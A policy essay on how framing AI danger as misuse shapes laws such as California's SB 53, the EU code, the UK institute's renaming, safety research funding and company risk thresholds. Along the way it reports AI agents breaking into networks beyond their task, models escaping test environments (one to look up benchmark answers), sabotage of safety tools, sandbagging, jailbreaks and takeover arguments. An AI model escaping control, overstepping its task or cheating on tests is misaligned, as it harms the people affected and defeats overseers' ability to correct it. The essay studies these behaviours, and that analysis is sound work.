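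MIT's automated classification of the whole AI Incident Database tags about half of the incidents as intentional. Its largest category is "malicious actors", mostly because of fraud and scams. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Hoffmann's sample had a larger share of unintentional harm, perhaps because she put unclear cases in that group. The rise may be real, since tools for faking voices and video have become much better and cheaper. But scams are also easy to report because they have a victim, a sum of money and a culprit. The catalogue of AI agents, by contrast, shows growth mainly in incidents without an attacker.

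What counts as misuse can depend on how a company describes its product. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classifies 1,901 incidents by whether the harm arose from misuse or from the use the provider intended. Its coders take the intended use from the provider's own description where they can, so a company that describes its product's purpose narrowly will have more of the harm counted as misuse.

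## How the misuse account shapes laws and official bodies

Whether officials see an AI harm as misuse affects what they do about it. If the danger is a criminal who orders an AI agent to attack a hospital, a government can lengthen sentences for hackers, require AI companies to check who their customers are and make their models refuse such requests, limit the release of the most capable models, and keep advanced chips from hostile states. Most of these measures would do little about the security company's agent, whose user was an honest customer. For that danger, a government needs tests of how models behave, reports of past incidents, independent audits and the power to halt a model. If four companies released their agents early because each feared the others would release first, the government could make them pay for the damage, or set a minimum testing period so that no company loses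 customers by waiting.

Many measures work against more than one danger:

| Measure | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for users | Yes | No | No |
| Customer checks | Yes | No | No |
| Refusals and content filters | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Slightly | Could ease or worsen a race |
| Limits on model release | Yes | Yes | Partly |
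| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests of model behaviour | Partly | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Power to halt a model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Developer liability | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on pace and competition | No | Partly | Yes |

These are rough judgements, and the details of a measure can change them. A reporting rule that covers only attacks would miss the security company's agent. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires protection of weights against a model that copies itself out of storage, although people usually think of such protection as a defence against thieves. So a government that thinks only about bad actors may still pass laws that help against misalignment, depending on how it words them.

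### Where most of the laws are

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The most widespread laws it describes deal with deliberate harm. Nearly all states prohibit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. By contrast, Illinois was only the third state to pass a comprehensive safety law for frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

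This is some evidence that legislators find misuse easier to act on, but deepfakes were also common well before AI agents could break into anything. A law can be hard to write even when there is a culprit. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could also deter parody and satire.

States have also addressed harm that nobody intends. Colorado's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their guide, the state had delayed the law until at least June 2026. Of the six kinds of harm in the guide, biased decisions, job losses and psychological harm often involve no bad actor.

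### From safety to security

Governments named both dangers early on. At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, countries including Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia agreed that frontier AI could bring substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", according to the UK government's summary of the Bletchley Declaration.

Fifteen months later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people using AI to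 do harm. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a "criminal misuse team" that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

The letter shows how official language can reduce AI danger to misuse, but Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account on the same day. In his statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and warned of risks not just from "malicious actors misusing AI models, but from the models themselves", which he said Britain could not afford to ignore. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords that day. Someone who read only the letter would conclude that the government had stopped worrying about misalignment, although the statement suggests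 it had not.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Its later research partly supports them. The institute investigated its own agents' actions against real people in the 2026 hacking challenge, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether leading models would sabotage safety research. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without singling out misuse. The renaming could still have shifted staff or money towards crime, which published research alone would not reveal.

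Some criticism of the renaming was about military use of AI rather than rogue AI. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now saw the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the systems' own vulnerabilities could threaten national security. On this view, a government that concentrates on hostile users may overlook the risks of its own use of AI.

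The United States dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, told respondents that CAISI evaluates the capabilities and security risks of American and foreign AI systems, "focusing on threats like cyberattacks and bioweapons". It also told them that CAISI exists only by executive action, so a future administration could weaken or abolish it.

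That description is a pollster's and doesn't define a legal remit, but it points to a limit of security testing. Testing whether a model *can* break into a hospital helps against both misuse and misalignment, since a criminal and a misaligned agent both need that ability. It doesn't show whether the model *would* break in without being asked. The EU code distinguishes what a model can do (capabilities) from what it tends to do (propensities) and asks companies to consider both.

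### Guidance about misuse

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2024 published the draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. The draft asked developers to list the ways malicious actors might misuse a model, decide how much misuse risk was unacceptable, and deploy the model only where they could manage that risk. It also asked them to collect information about misuse after release and respond to it.

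Shahi and Conner (2024), of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, objected that the draft focused on the company that first develops a model. Many people reach a model through another company's product. ChatGPT users could report a harmful answer to OpenAI, but users of Snapchat's My AI, which was based on ChatGPT, could report one only to Snapchat. A company in Snapchat's position has little reason to pass on complaints that it has broken the developer's rules. Shahi and Conner wanted the guidance to require reporting between users, deployers and developers. They also pointed out that many of its recommendations assume a developer can monitor its model and restrict access, which is much harder once anyone can download the weights.

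They did not object to the focus on misuse, and a document about one danger does not have to cover the others. But their main proposal would also help with misalignment. If the hospital complains to the security company that ran the intruding agent, the developer may never learn that its model ignores limits. Requiring the company to pass on the complaint would help whether the cause was a criminal, a misaligned agent or an old list of addresses. NIST later revised the draft.

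### The 2026 calls for human control

By late 2026, some leaders were talking more about human control of AI than about its misuse by criminals. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office reported that Andy Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and had warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A week earlier, UN secretary-general António Guterres had asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

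Burnham's warning about self-improvement can't be reduced to misuse, because the danger it describes needs no bad actor. But the demand for "human control" is vague. The criminal who directs an agent through every step of the hospital attack has complete control of the agent. A rule that humans must stay in control would have to specify which humans, and what they may do with that control.

### What the laws actually cover

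The findings in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Large developers, which the law defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

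SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in two parts. One is the scale of the harm: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other is what the model does in that incident, which must be at least one of these:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
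- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the item about weapons clearly describes misuse, and even it doesn't mention the user's intentions. The item on cyberattacks and crimes depends on how much a human supervised the model, and the item on evading control describes a danger that can arise without a malicious person.

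New York and Illinois use the same definition almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. The three laws differ more in how they find out whether something has gone wrong:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
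|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three lets officials halt a model because it is dangerous. In Illinois, an auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own published framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass. Still, an auditor with access to unredacted documents could discover that a company had promised to test for misalignment and hadn't done so.

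The European code lists four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mainly about what people could do with a model, although the first of them includes accidents. The code treats misalignment as a possible source of risk, along with power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or people's rights. That word describes Claude Mythos 5's break-ins well. CSET notes that companies must also consider other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

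According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights, which the final list of four risks omits. An AI system can infringe people's rights without anyone intending it, for example if it is biased, so the change removed a danger that often has no bad actor. But the drafters kept loss of control, so they seem to have narrowed the list towards severe, sudden harms more than towards deliberate ones. The American laws do the same by requiring 50 serious casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

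### The hospital under SB 53

The New Mexico attack, as reported, came nowhere near SB 53's threshold, so it would not have counted even if an AI agent had carried it out. Suppose instead that the hospital's systems fail for a week and more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injuries, and that the agent runs on a frontier model, which the law defines as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. No court appears to have interpreted the definition yet, but a plain reading gives these results:

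| What happened | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gives one order and leaves the agent to it | Probably | It is a cyberattack without human supervision |
| A criminal directs the agent step by step | Probably not | A human supervised the attack |
| The security company's agent knowingly goes through the hospital | Probably | It is an unsupervised cyberattack, and the agent may have evaded its user's control |
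| The agent works from an old list of addresses | Unclear | The law does not define "cyberattack" or say whether one can happen by mistake |
| Four companies release early, and one agent shuts down the hospital | The shutdown perhaps, but not the race | The definition concerns what one model does in one incident |

SB 53's definition is least likely to cover the criminal who is most involved in a cyberattack. A lawyer could argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful human oversight", but the law doesn't require the supervisor to be honest. This may not be a mistake, since ordinary criminal law already covers a person who directs every step of a cyberattack, and legislators may have wanted SB 53 to cover what existing law handles badly. Either way, we would expect a law that treated AI danger as misuse to be most likely to cover this criminal.

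The single-incident rule excludes some structural harm. If ten hospitals bought AI agents that had been rushed to market, and a separate failure at each one seriously injured six patients, the total would be 60, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

SB 53's reporting rules go further. A developer must report a loss of control that causes even one death or injury, with no minimum of 50. The developer would therefore have to report an incident in which the security company's agent escaped control and one patient was hurt, but generally not if a criminal was directing the agent, unless someone also tampered with or stole the model's weights. The law doesn't define "loss of control", however, so a developer could argue that an agent that overstepped its task but stopped when told to was never out of control.

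The rules would have missed most of the incidents of 2026. Claude's break-ins and the false murder tip caused no reported deaths or injuries, so SB 53 probably did not require them to be reported. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models came closer to meeting these conditions when they escaped on their way to Hugging Face, although breaking through a software flaw may not count as "deception".

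Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped much. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. A legal deadline does not help a company notice what its agents have done, and a company that monitors its agents badly may have less to report.

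### Regulating the use or the developer

Many people who accept that AI can cause unintended harm still think the law should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, object that limits on model releases burden toolmakers instead of malicious actors. In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, California governor Gavin Newsom similarly complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models without considering whether anyone was deploying them in high-risk settings.

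A developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything people will do with it, whereas a hospital or a bank knows what it is using the model for. Most harmful uses, such as hacking and fraud, are already crimes. Rules about use can also stay the same when the technology changes, while a threshold like 10^26 operations may become outdated. Curl and Rozenshtein add that measures aimed at chips or models tend to be blunter than those aimed at applications.

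*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the central problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Restricting what a model can do may prevent some harmful uses, but it can also block legitimate ones, sometimes more than the harmful uses it prevents. For example, the paper mentions that the image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

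The trade-off can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a restriction stops *m* harmful uses, each of which would do harm *H*, and blocks *u* legitimate uses, each worth *V*. It does more good than harm if

*mH* > *uV*, or equivalently *H*/*V* > *u*/*m*.

Suppose a million people ask a model for help with hacking tools, and 100 of them are criminals. A crude filter stops 80 of the criminals and wrongly blocks 5 percent of everyone else, or 49,995 people. The filter is worth having only if preventing the average crime does at least 625 times as much good as answering the average blocked request. If the developer checks customers and lets verified security professionals through, it might wrongly block only 1,000 people while still stopping 80 criminals, and the required ratio falls to 12.5. Both ratios should be higher in practice, because some of the 80 criminals will use another model.

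The same policy can be sensible for one danger and foolish for another. A biological weapon could do so much harm that blocking thousands of legitimate requests might be justified, but a filter for scam emails would block many harmless emails to prevent fairly small losses. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting capabilities is warranted when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to do it. They prefer to look for interventions along what they call the Misuse Chain, which runs from getting the capability to causing the harm to dealing with the aftermath. For a toxin, controlling the ingredients may work better than controlling information about it. Measures at other points in the chain include export controls on chips, ways of tracing AI-written text and punishment for the offender.

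The trade-off is different for misalignment. If a developer trains an agent to stay out of networks marked off limits, a legitimate security company loses nothing it wants and gets a better product. Tests still delay a release, and an agent that keeps asking for permission is less convenient, but the developer does not have to turn away honest customers to prevent harm. An argument against regulating developers that rests on the Misuse-Use Tradeoff is therefore much weaker against tests for misalignment.

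Laws that regulate use can also cover more than bad actors. Colorado's law applies to particular uses, such as high-risk decisions, and covers unintended discrimination. A similar law could require the security company to limit its agent's permissions before any test. That would address much of the hospital case without regulating the model's developer.

Regulating only the use of models would not deal with the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. A law that applies only once a customer uses a model comes too late if the model escapes before release. This is the strongest reason for regulating at least some development. Supporters of use regulation could reasonably reply that a company testing a model is also using it, but a law on that basis would in effect regulate developers. SB 53 takes roughly this approach by requiring large developers to send the state regular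 summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

### What voters want from the law

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, only 8 percent chose to have no regulation of AI systems and make users responsible for all illegal activity. Seventy-eight percent preferred to make companies build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as people making bioweapons with AI's help or a system escaping human control. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

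The answers are good evidence that few voters want a law that relies entirely on punishing users, whatever they think the danger is, although the pollsters labelled that option "No regulation", which may have put people off. The share of people who reduce AI danger to misuse may be higher than 8 percent, because someone who worries only about terrorists still has a good reason to choose guardrails that stop bioweapons.

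Other answers show concern about both hostile people and loss of control. When asked about their main goal for AI policy, 71 percent of voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies, and 17 percent chose freedom for developers. In the same poll, 84 percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it. At least 55 percent must therefore have given both answers. Fewer probably hold both opinions firmly, because the statement about control presented the risk as a fact and some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads them.

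Support for particular measures was high even when the question mentioned only misuse:

| Proposal | Support | Danger mentioned in the question |
|---|---|---|
| An "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | None |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | Weaponisation by bad actors |
| Stronger cybersecurity at AI companies | 70% | Foreign governments obtaining the technology |
| Protection for AI whistleblowers | 69% | Risks to health, safety or national security |
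| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64% | Use of the technology by adversaries |
| A law to make CAISI permanent | 64% | Cyberattacks and bioweapons |

We can't tell from the percentages which account of danger is more persuasive, because the questions differed in other ways too. For instance, people were simply asked whether they agreed with an off switch, while the other questions gave arguments on both sides. The poll results are consistent with those of the Engagious focus groups, whose participants supported safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. A politician who talks only about bad actors could therefore win support for mandatory tests, but the people who write the rules would decide whether those tests also cover misalignment.

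### Whether framing explains these choices

Officials may talk about misuse because they think of AI danger as misuse, and then make policy accordingly, though there are other explanations. The British renaming is the best evidence for this one. Kyle justified the new name in his letter by citing four kinds of crime and attack, and the announcement came with a team to fight crime.

Governments already have ministries and agencies that deal with criminals and hostile states, and an institute that wants data, staff and political support from those bodies has good reason to describe its work in terms they already use. The Home Office can help investigate people who use AI for fraud, but no ministry has long experience with machines that pursue the wrong goal. A minister who took misalignment seriously might therefore still have created the criminal misuse team first. Kyle's statement to Parliament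 fits this explanation better than the idea that he thought only of bad actors.

Misuse is also easier to prove. Courts and legislators know what a cyberattack or a fraud is, but Apollo Research points out that loss of control still has no agreed definition. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, "if ever", AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. A cautious official could concentrate on the better-understood danger without denying the other. But SB 53 and the EU code both include loss of control despite the uncertainty. Under one of the EU code's principles, companies should take account of trends in research and adoption when the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

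Bargaining explains some of what is missing from the laws. After lawmakers passed New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise adopted much of California's wording but kept the 72-hour deadline. MultiState also reports that it reduced the fines and left out independent audits and whistleblower protections that had been in earlier versions. If a focus on misuse had driven the changes, the clause about models that evade control would have been the obvious one to cut. The negotiators kept it and dropped measures that would have helped against every danger. This looks more like an effort to reduce the burden on companies, although MultiState does not establish how much of it was due to lobbying.

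Illinois later showed that audits were politically possible. The state senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

New York and Illinois largely copied California's definition, so the three state laws don't reflect three separate decisions to include loss of control. California legislators were discussing the danger before that definition appeared in SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, SB 1047, mentions the "loss of control of autonomous AI systems". After SB 1047 was vetoed, the state convened an expert working group, and SB 53 draws on its recommendations, according to the sponsor's press release, published by the California State Senate. Experts were closely involved in Europe too. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the EU code, and he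 also led the report that Kyle cited to Parliament.

Misalignment seems to appear in official texts that specialists help write, while misuse seems to dominate when ministers explain policy to a wider audience. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and nobody appears to have counted how often officials mention each danger in speeches, statutes and budgets over the same period. With such a count, researchers could at least tell whether the language changed before or after the policy.

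These laws address structural risk much less than misalignment. SB 53's definition covers one model in one incident, and the EU code's list of risk sources includes conflict between AI systems but not competition between the companies that build them. The focus on misuse may have contributed to this, but competition between governments is a more practical obstacle. A state that made its developers wait six months would worry about losing them to another state, and a country would worry about losing to another country. The same fear made the four hospital software companies release too early. An international agreement could reduce that fear, but the four subjects Burnham listed for the Manchester Compact do not include the pace of development.

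## How the misuse account shapes safety research and its funding

A law can make a developer test its models, but researchers have to invent the tests first, and what they invent depends on the danger they have in mind. To learn whether a criminal could use an agent against a hospital, a tester can build a copy of the hospital's network, order the agent to break in and count how often it succeeds. It is harder to learn whether the agent would break in without being told to. The tester might give it a legitimate job at a billing firm, mark the hospital as off limits, leave open a shortcut through the hospital's servers and see whether the agent takes it. If the agent stays out, that may be only because it recognised the test.

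### What each danger asks of researchers

Developers guard against misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that this model rates highly. If the raters prefer a refusal over a recipe for nerve gas, the chatbot learns to refuse. Users then look for *jailbreaks*, wordings that get around the refusal, and researchers try to make models resist them. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model learns less of it.

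Other misuse researchers measure how much a model could help an attacker. NIST has published results from ExploitBench, a test that divides the development of a software attack into milestones and counts the tasks in which a model reaches each one. For biological weapons, researchers have compared attack plans from people who had only the internet with plans from people who also had a language model. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two such studies that found no significant difference, and later company tests in which models did help.

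Misalignment researchers need to know what goals a model has. *Interpretability* researchers study the network's internal activity, for instance by training a probe to detect what the network represents. Some also insert a representation, such as one related to honesty, to change how the model behaves. Others test for deception or recklessness, as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence in its records and reran Claude Mythos 5. Still others look for training methods that keep a model's goals stable in situations unlike its training. *AI control* researchers assume all of this may fail and try to limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

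The two kinds of work overlap a great deal. Developers usually use human feedback to make a model "helpful, harmless and honest" at once. Training for harmlessness mostly protects against users who ask for dangerous things, while training for honesty protects against a model that misleads its users. A paper that improves the method could count as research on either danger, so dividing safety research by danger involves some guesswork.

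### Moonshot's filter

The Chinese company Moonshot has published an unusually clear measurement of what one method of preventing misuse achieved. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks.

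Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). If a criminal downloads the new model, it will still solve more than twice as many tasks as K3.

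Moonshot had the narrower aim of not publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of hacking ability. By its own figures it succeeded, at least relative to DeepSeek. The released model scores almost five points below DeepSeek's, whereas the unfiltered version would have scored almost five points above it.

Filtering makes particular sense for an open model because refusals are easy to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which a tiny amount of further training overwrote them. Developers also can't recall the weights once they are released, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, American and British agencies found that K3's safeguards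 did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. Teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than getting it to use one it was trained to withhold, though someone with the weights and enough hacking data could try.

Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, without any malicious user asking it to. Removing hacking data could make a model worse at escaping through software flaws, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model less inclined to cheat. Moonshot could report the effect on hacking ability to the nearest half a percentage point, but measuring the inclination to cheat as precisely would require a test that the model could not recognise.

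### Who pays for what

Grant programmes give some idea of which dangers funders care about, provided one goes by each funder's description of its own programme. Three of the larger public calls look like this:

| Programme | Amount | What the funder asked for | Closest danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's systemic safety grants, 2024 | £8.5 million | Protecting society from deepfakes, cyberattacks and unexpected AI failures | Mixed |
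| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call, February 2025 | About $40 million | Work in 21 areas, including deception, interpretability and control | Mostly misalignment |
| UK institute's Alignment Project, from July 2025 | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | Ways to keep AI systems doing what people intend | Misalignment |

The foundation Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had chosen 60 projects in eight countries to fund with money from companies and charities as well as the British government.

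In these figures, misalignment gets most of the money, the opposite of what one would expect if funders thought only of bad actors. But three programmes are a small sample, and all three are labelled as safety programmes. Much of the money spent against misuse is classed as something else. For example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $29.5 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws. A count of AI safety grants would probably omit these prizes.

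A single label can also cover both misuse and misalignment. Researchers funded under "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", one of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, might study criminals who trick a chatbot or a chatbot that misbehaves for honest users. Someone would have to read the funded proposals to divide the $40 million properly between the two.

Counts of published papers have the same problem. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted them into nine technical approaches, most of which apply to both misuse and accidents. They also warned that companies may keep some research secret because it would help attackers. If so, paper counts will understate misuse work in particular, because, at least for now, a jailbreaker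 gains more from reading about a company's defences than a misaligned model does.

They did identify three neglected subjects that companies had little incentive to pursue: building misaligned models to study them, safety among many interacting AI systems, and designing systems to be safe from the start. None of the three is mainly about bad actors. Anthropic has since done more work on the first, including a 2025 experiment on a coding model that began to sabotage safety tools. Harm from many interacting systems is closer to structural risk, and a company that pays to study it will share the benefit with all its competitors.

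Page counts in company reports are a cruder measure, but a more recent one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has 186 pages, and its section on misalignment takes up at least 67 of them. That is a lot of attention for a danger that companies are said to neglect. The length may also reflect how hard misalignment is to assess, because a company with a reliable test could report the result in a paragraph.

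### Thresholds

Leading companies also publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release or use without stronger protection. These frameworks affect research directly, because a company that promises to act at a threshold needs a way to tell when a model has reached it.

| Framework | Mainly misuse | Mainly the AI's own conduct | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
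| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Topics for further research, without full thresholds | AI that improves AI |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Ability to evade oversight | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Automated AI research |

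OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the "high" threshold for biology at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can at least begin to check this with novices in a laboratory. The same document lists *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, only as a research category. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does have a level for misalignment, which a model reaches when it is stealthy enough and aware enough of its situation that the company cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. Even this level is based on what the model could do, so a model could reach it without wanting to undermine anyone.

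Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly because of high-stakes human misuse, and that its commitments on misalignment lay in the future. They published the report as practice for those commitments and judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low. Less than a year later, the company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report.

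A written threshold doesn't settle much if people disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Companies can also change what happens at a threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change applies to every danger, so a preference for focusing on misuse would not explain it.

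### METR's review of the misalignment case

Anthropic argues in eight claims that the risk from misalignment is low. It claims, among other things, that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The argument needs so many parts because no single test would detect a model that hides its aims.

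In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

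This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so the criticism is probably close to what they would have written without the veto. The reassurance is also worrying. If the risk is low mostly because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

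Misuse safeguards also fail. The commentary on the August report mentions that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers it uses to block requests about chemical and biological weapons. Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it could work out how long the gap had lasted. A company that discovered a hidden aim in one of its models would find it much harder to establish when the aim had first appeared or what else it had affected.

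### When obedience helps the criminal

Some research on preventing misalignment could make misuse worse. A criminal who orders an agent to attack a hospital needs it to follow his plan for hours without straying from it. A training method that stops a security company's agent from overstepping its task could also make the criminal's agent more dependable.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this worry into an argument about artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI superior to people in virtually all cognitive abilities. They use a narrow definition of alignment, on which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system this powerful would have a reason to take control from people because of instrumental convergence. An aligned one would do what its operators want, which might be to rule everyone else. A misaligned system would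 be little help with such a plan because it would not reliably follow their instructions. Alignment therefore removes the danger of the system itself taking control, but also makes it controllable enough for a would-be dictator to use.

Critics dispute the danger of AI takeover. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that moderate power is often enough to achieve a goal, so a system has little reason to seek extreme power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. A system with the goal "have fun tonight" can stop early, but one with the goal "maximize pleasure" can always use more resources. They think companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, but claim only that the danger is credible enough to take seriously.

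They do not think that alignment must increase misuse by definition, because much depends on whose goals the system serves. A system that serves its owner leaves everyone else exposed, while one that serves everyone whose interests matter morally leaves nobody to exploit. In practice, though, people can retrain a system after its makers have finished with it. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can try a jailbreak. A person who can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) can use human feedback to give it new behaviors. Someone with the weights can do anything its developers could. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a version of the feedback method in which a language model does the rating, admits that this makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

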